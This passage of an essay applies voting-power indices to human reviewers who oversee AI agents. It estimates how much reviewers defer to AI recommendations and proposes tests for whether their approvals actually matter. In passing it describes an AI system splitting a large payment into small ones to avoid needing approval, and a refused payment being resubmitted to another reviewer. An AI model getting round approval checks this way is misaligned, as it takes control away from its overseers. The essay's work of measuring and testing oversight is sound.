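| 100 | 74% | 25% |
| 200 | 98% | 25% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 25% |

The gap comes from different assumptions about how the small members vote. The large member decides whenever the small members' yes votes come to between 30 and 50 percent of the total. If 200 small members each vote by a separate coin toss, this happens more than 99.9 percent of the time, because their yes and no votes nearly balance. If they all share one unknown probability of voting yes, it happens only when that probability is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent, which is a quarter of the time.

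The Banzhaf index matches expert opinion here because it assumes that voters decide independently, an assumption Gelman and colleagues found to be false in elections. Small shareholders may be more independent than voters in elections. A more likely explanation is that most small shareholders don't vote, which can make a block of 20 percent a majority of the votes cast. If so, the index gives the right answer for a reason that isn't in its model, and we shouldn't expect it to do as well for a board where everybody votes.

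Prigge (2007), in *The Performance of Measures of Shareholder Influence*, judged influence not by expert opinion but by how many members of a company's supervisory and management boards had ties to a given shareholder. The sample covered listed German companies from 1997 to 2000. For the largest shareholder, the plain percentage of votes explained board ties as well as any index did, and the choice between Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik mattered little. For the second largest, the indices did better because they take account of the largest shareholder's strength, but simple adjustments to the vote percentage worked as well. When Prigge excluded companies with a majority shareholder, none of the measures explained board ties.

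That last result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use a score to measure influence. None of the indices predicted who got seats when there was no majority shareholder, which is where an index ought to help, since a majority shareholder is obviously in control.

A laboratory experiment can exclude most of the factors that interfere with such comparisons. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people with blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms, where vote trading was the main remaining political force. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, while the other indices and the plain share of votes did not. This fits Felsenthal and Machover's position quite well. An index can describe what the voting rule contributes, though other forces may outweigh that contribution outside the laboratory.

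### Moving a preference instead of a vote

One way to fix this is to include the preferences and the procedure that the indices leave out. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt made an early attempt in 1999. They worked out the result that strategic players would reach under a given procedure, then measured the average distance between that result and each player's favourite outcome. A player scores higher the shorter this distance is compared with the distance for somebody with no say.

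Napel and Widgrén object that this index measures success rather than influence. In their example, three voters choose between −1, 0 and 1 by majority, and 0 is the status quo. Voter 1 always wants 0, while each of the others is equally likely to want any of the three. The result differs from 0 only when voters 2 and 3 both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two of nine cases. Voter 1's average distance from the result is therefore 2/9, compared with 4/9 for each of the others, so the index ranks voter 1 as the most powerful. If voter 1 loses the right to vote, all nine results stay the same, and so do the scores. A person whose AI system has learned their tastes would likewise do well on this index without having any say.

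Their own measure asks how far the outcome moves when a player's preference moves. Suppose that three members choose a budget between 0 and 1 by majority, so the middle favourite wins. Write x* for the outcome and λ₁ for member 1's favourite. Member 1's power in a given situation is

∂x* / ∂λ₁,

the change in the outcome per small change in the favourite. Let the other two favour 0.2 and 0.9. If member 1 favours 0.5, the budget is 0.5, and it follows any small change of mind exactly, so the power is 1. If member 1 favours 0.1, the budget is 0.2, a small change of mind does nothing, and the power is 0.

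Averaging this over the situations that might arise gives a score for the future. If all three favourites are independent draws from one distribution, the average is 1/3, which is the Shapley–Shubik index. If members instead vote yes or no by coin toss, the same method gives the Banzhaf measure. The older indices are therefore special cases, and anybody who knows more about the members can include that knowledge in the average.

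Suppose member 1 is a person whose favourite could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other two members are AI systems with known aims.

| AI systems' favourite budgets | Person's power | Person's Shapley–Shubik index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.7 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/3 |

The person has influence when the AI systems disagree, but very little when they have nearly the same preferences. An index based only on the voting rule gives the same scores for both boards.

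This measure requires knowing what every member wants, and Felsenthal and Machover doubt that data on preferences are often good enough. Because it is a derivative, it also captures only small changes. The person who favours 0.1 has no power by this measure, yet switching to 0.5 would raise the budget from 0.2 to 0.5. Napel and Widgrén suggest a variant that would count this case by comparing the outcomes before and after a complete change of preference. Neither version measures what a member can force, since the person on both boards can force nothing alone.

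### Credit for a vote that wasn't needed

Abizadeh and Vetta's recursive measure gives partial credit for votes that weren't needed. Suppose five people decide by majority and all vote yes, so nobody has a swing. Abizadeh and Vetta find it implausible that the five caused the result together while no member played any part.

To work out the credit, start with a vote of three to two. All three yes votes are necessary, so each yes voter gets 1. In a vote of four to one, switch one yes vote to no at a time. This gives four different three-to-two votes, and a given yes voter is still on the yes side in three of them, so the credit is 3/4. In the unanimous vote, switching one member at a time gives five votes of four to one. A given member is still on the yes side in four of these, with a credit of 3/4 in each, so the credit is

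4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5.

In general, if a proposal needs q votes from members with equal votes and gets m, each yes voter's credit is q/m.

If one of the five approved without reading the proposal, that member's credit is still 3/5, because the vote counted towards the result. This gives the careless reviewer an appropriate share of the responsibility. But the recursion removes votes one by one and doesn't account for how members arrived at them, so a member who copies an AI system's recommendation gets as much credit as one who reached the same answer independently.

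### The reviewer who agrees

In the trial that Anthropic described in 2026, professional analysts chose the option their AI agent was randomly assigned to favour 86 percent of the time. The random assignment makes this rate informative about deference. If the agent's recommendations were usually right, a careful reviewer would also agree with most of them, so a high rate of agreement would not be evidence of deference.

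An analyst who ignored a random recommendation between two options would still match it half the time. If the analysts copied the agent with probability d and otherwise judged for themselves, they would agree with it at a rate of

d + (1 − d)/2.

For this to equal 86 percent, d must be 72 percent. The figure will vary with the task and the reviewer, and it comes from judgment calls, where people may defer more than they would when checking an invoice. The payment system can illustrate its effect. If the agents toss coins, the vote of the person, H, decides the result three times in four. But H's own judgment can decide it only when H isn't copying, so the chance that it does is (1 − d) × 3/4.

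| How often H copies the recommendation | H's Banzhaf measure | Chance that H's own judgment decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 72% | 75% | 21% |
| Always | 75% | 0% |

The last column is Napel and Widgrén's idea applied to a yes-or-no decision: change what H thinks and see whether the result changes.

Deference also undoes the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose two people must confirm a biometric match, so each has a power to prevent action of 1, whether or not they check. A person who really checks spots 80 percent of false matches. If both always check, and their mistakes are independent, 4 percent of false matches get through. If each accepts the system's match without checking 72 percent of the time, each stops only 22.4 percent of false matches (0.28 × 0.8), and 60 percent get through both. If the two defer in the same cases, perhaps because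 both trust matches with a high confidence score, 73 percent get through.

However, a low refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers are powerless. Leech notes that many fund managers avoid voting at company meetings and instead put pressure on management in private, where everyone knows how many votes they hold. An AI system trained on past refusals may similarly stop proposing what its reviewer would reject, in which case the reviewer shapes every proposal while refusing almost none.

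A company can tell these cases apart by adding invoices with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. It can also ask reviewers to apply a stricter standard for a month. If the payments that go out change, either because reviewers refuse some or because the system adjusts its proposals, the reviewers' judgment has an effect. If nothing changes even though the stricter standard should have excluded some payments, the approvals are a formality.

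### Reading a reported score

To interpret a statement such as "people hold 60 percent of the power", a reader needs to know the game behind it, meaning the players, their actions and the outcome that counts as winning. Checking this may show that several votes belong to one operator, or that the AI system can split a large payment into small ones that need no approval. If the score describes the wrong game, choosing a better index won't fix it.

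The next step is to find out how the calculation assumes that people and AI systems vote. Recomputing the score under another assumption takes little work. H's score in the payment system changes only slightly, from 3/4 if the agents vote independently to 2/3 if they share one unknown probability of voting yes. The same change took the score of Sun Life's largest shareholder from 98 percent to 28 percent. When the gap is that wide, a single percentage mostly reflects the assumption, so a report should give both figures or neither.

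Time and information limit what reviewers can do. A person who has eight hours to approve 200 payments has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, that person can check 48 of them and must take the other 152 on trust, so d is at least 76 percent even without laziness or pressure. H's judgment would then decide at most 18 percent of the results, compared with a Banzhaf measure of 75 percent. Extra time won't help if the reviewer's only evidence is a summary written by the system under review.

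Finally, somebody should test the formal right by using it. A company can refuse a test payment and find out in an afternoon whether the refusal stops the payment or the system submits it again to another reviewer. If the money leaves the account anyway, the reviewer is a null player in the game as the company actually runs it. The company should also check whether employees who refuse often get into trouble for slowing things down.
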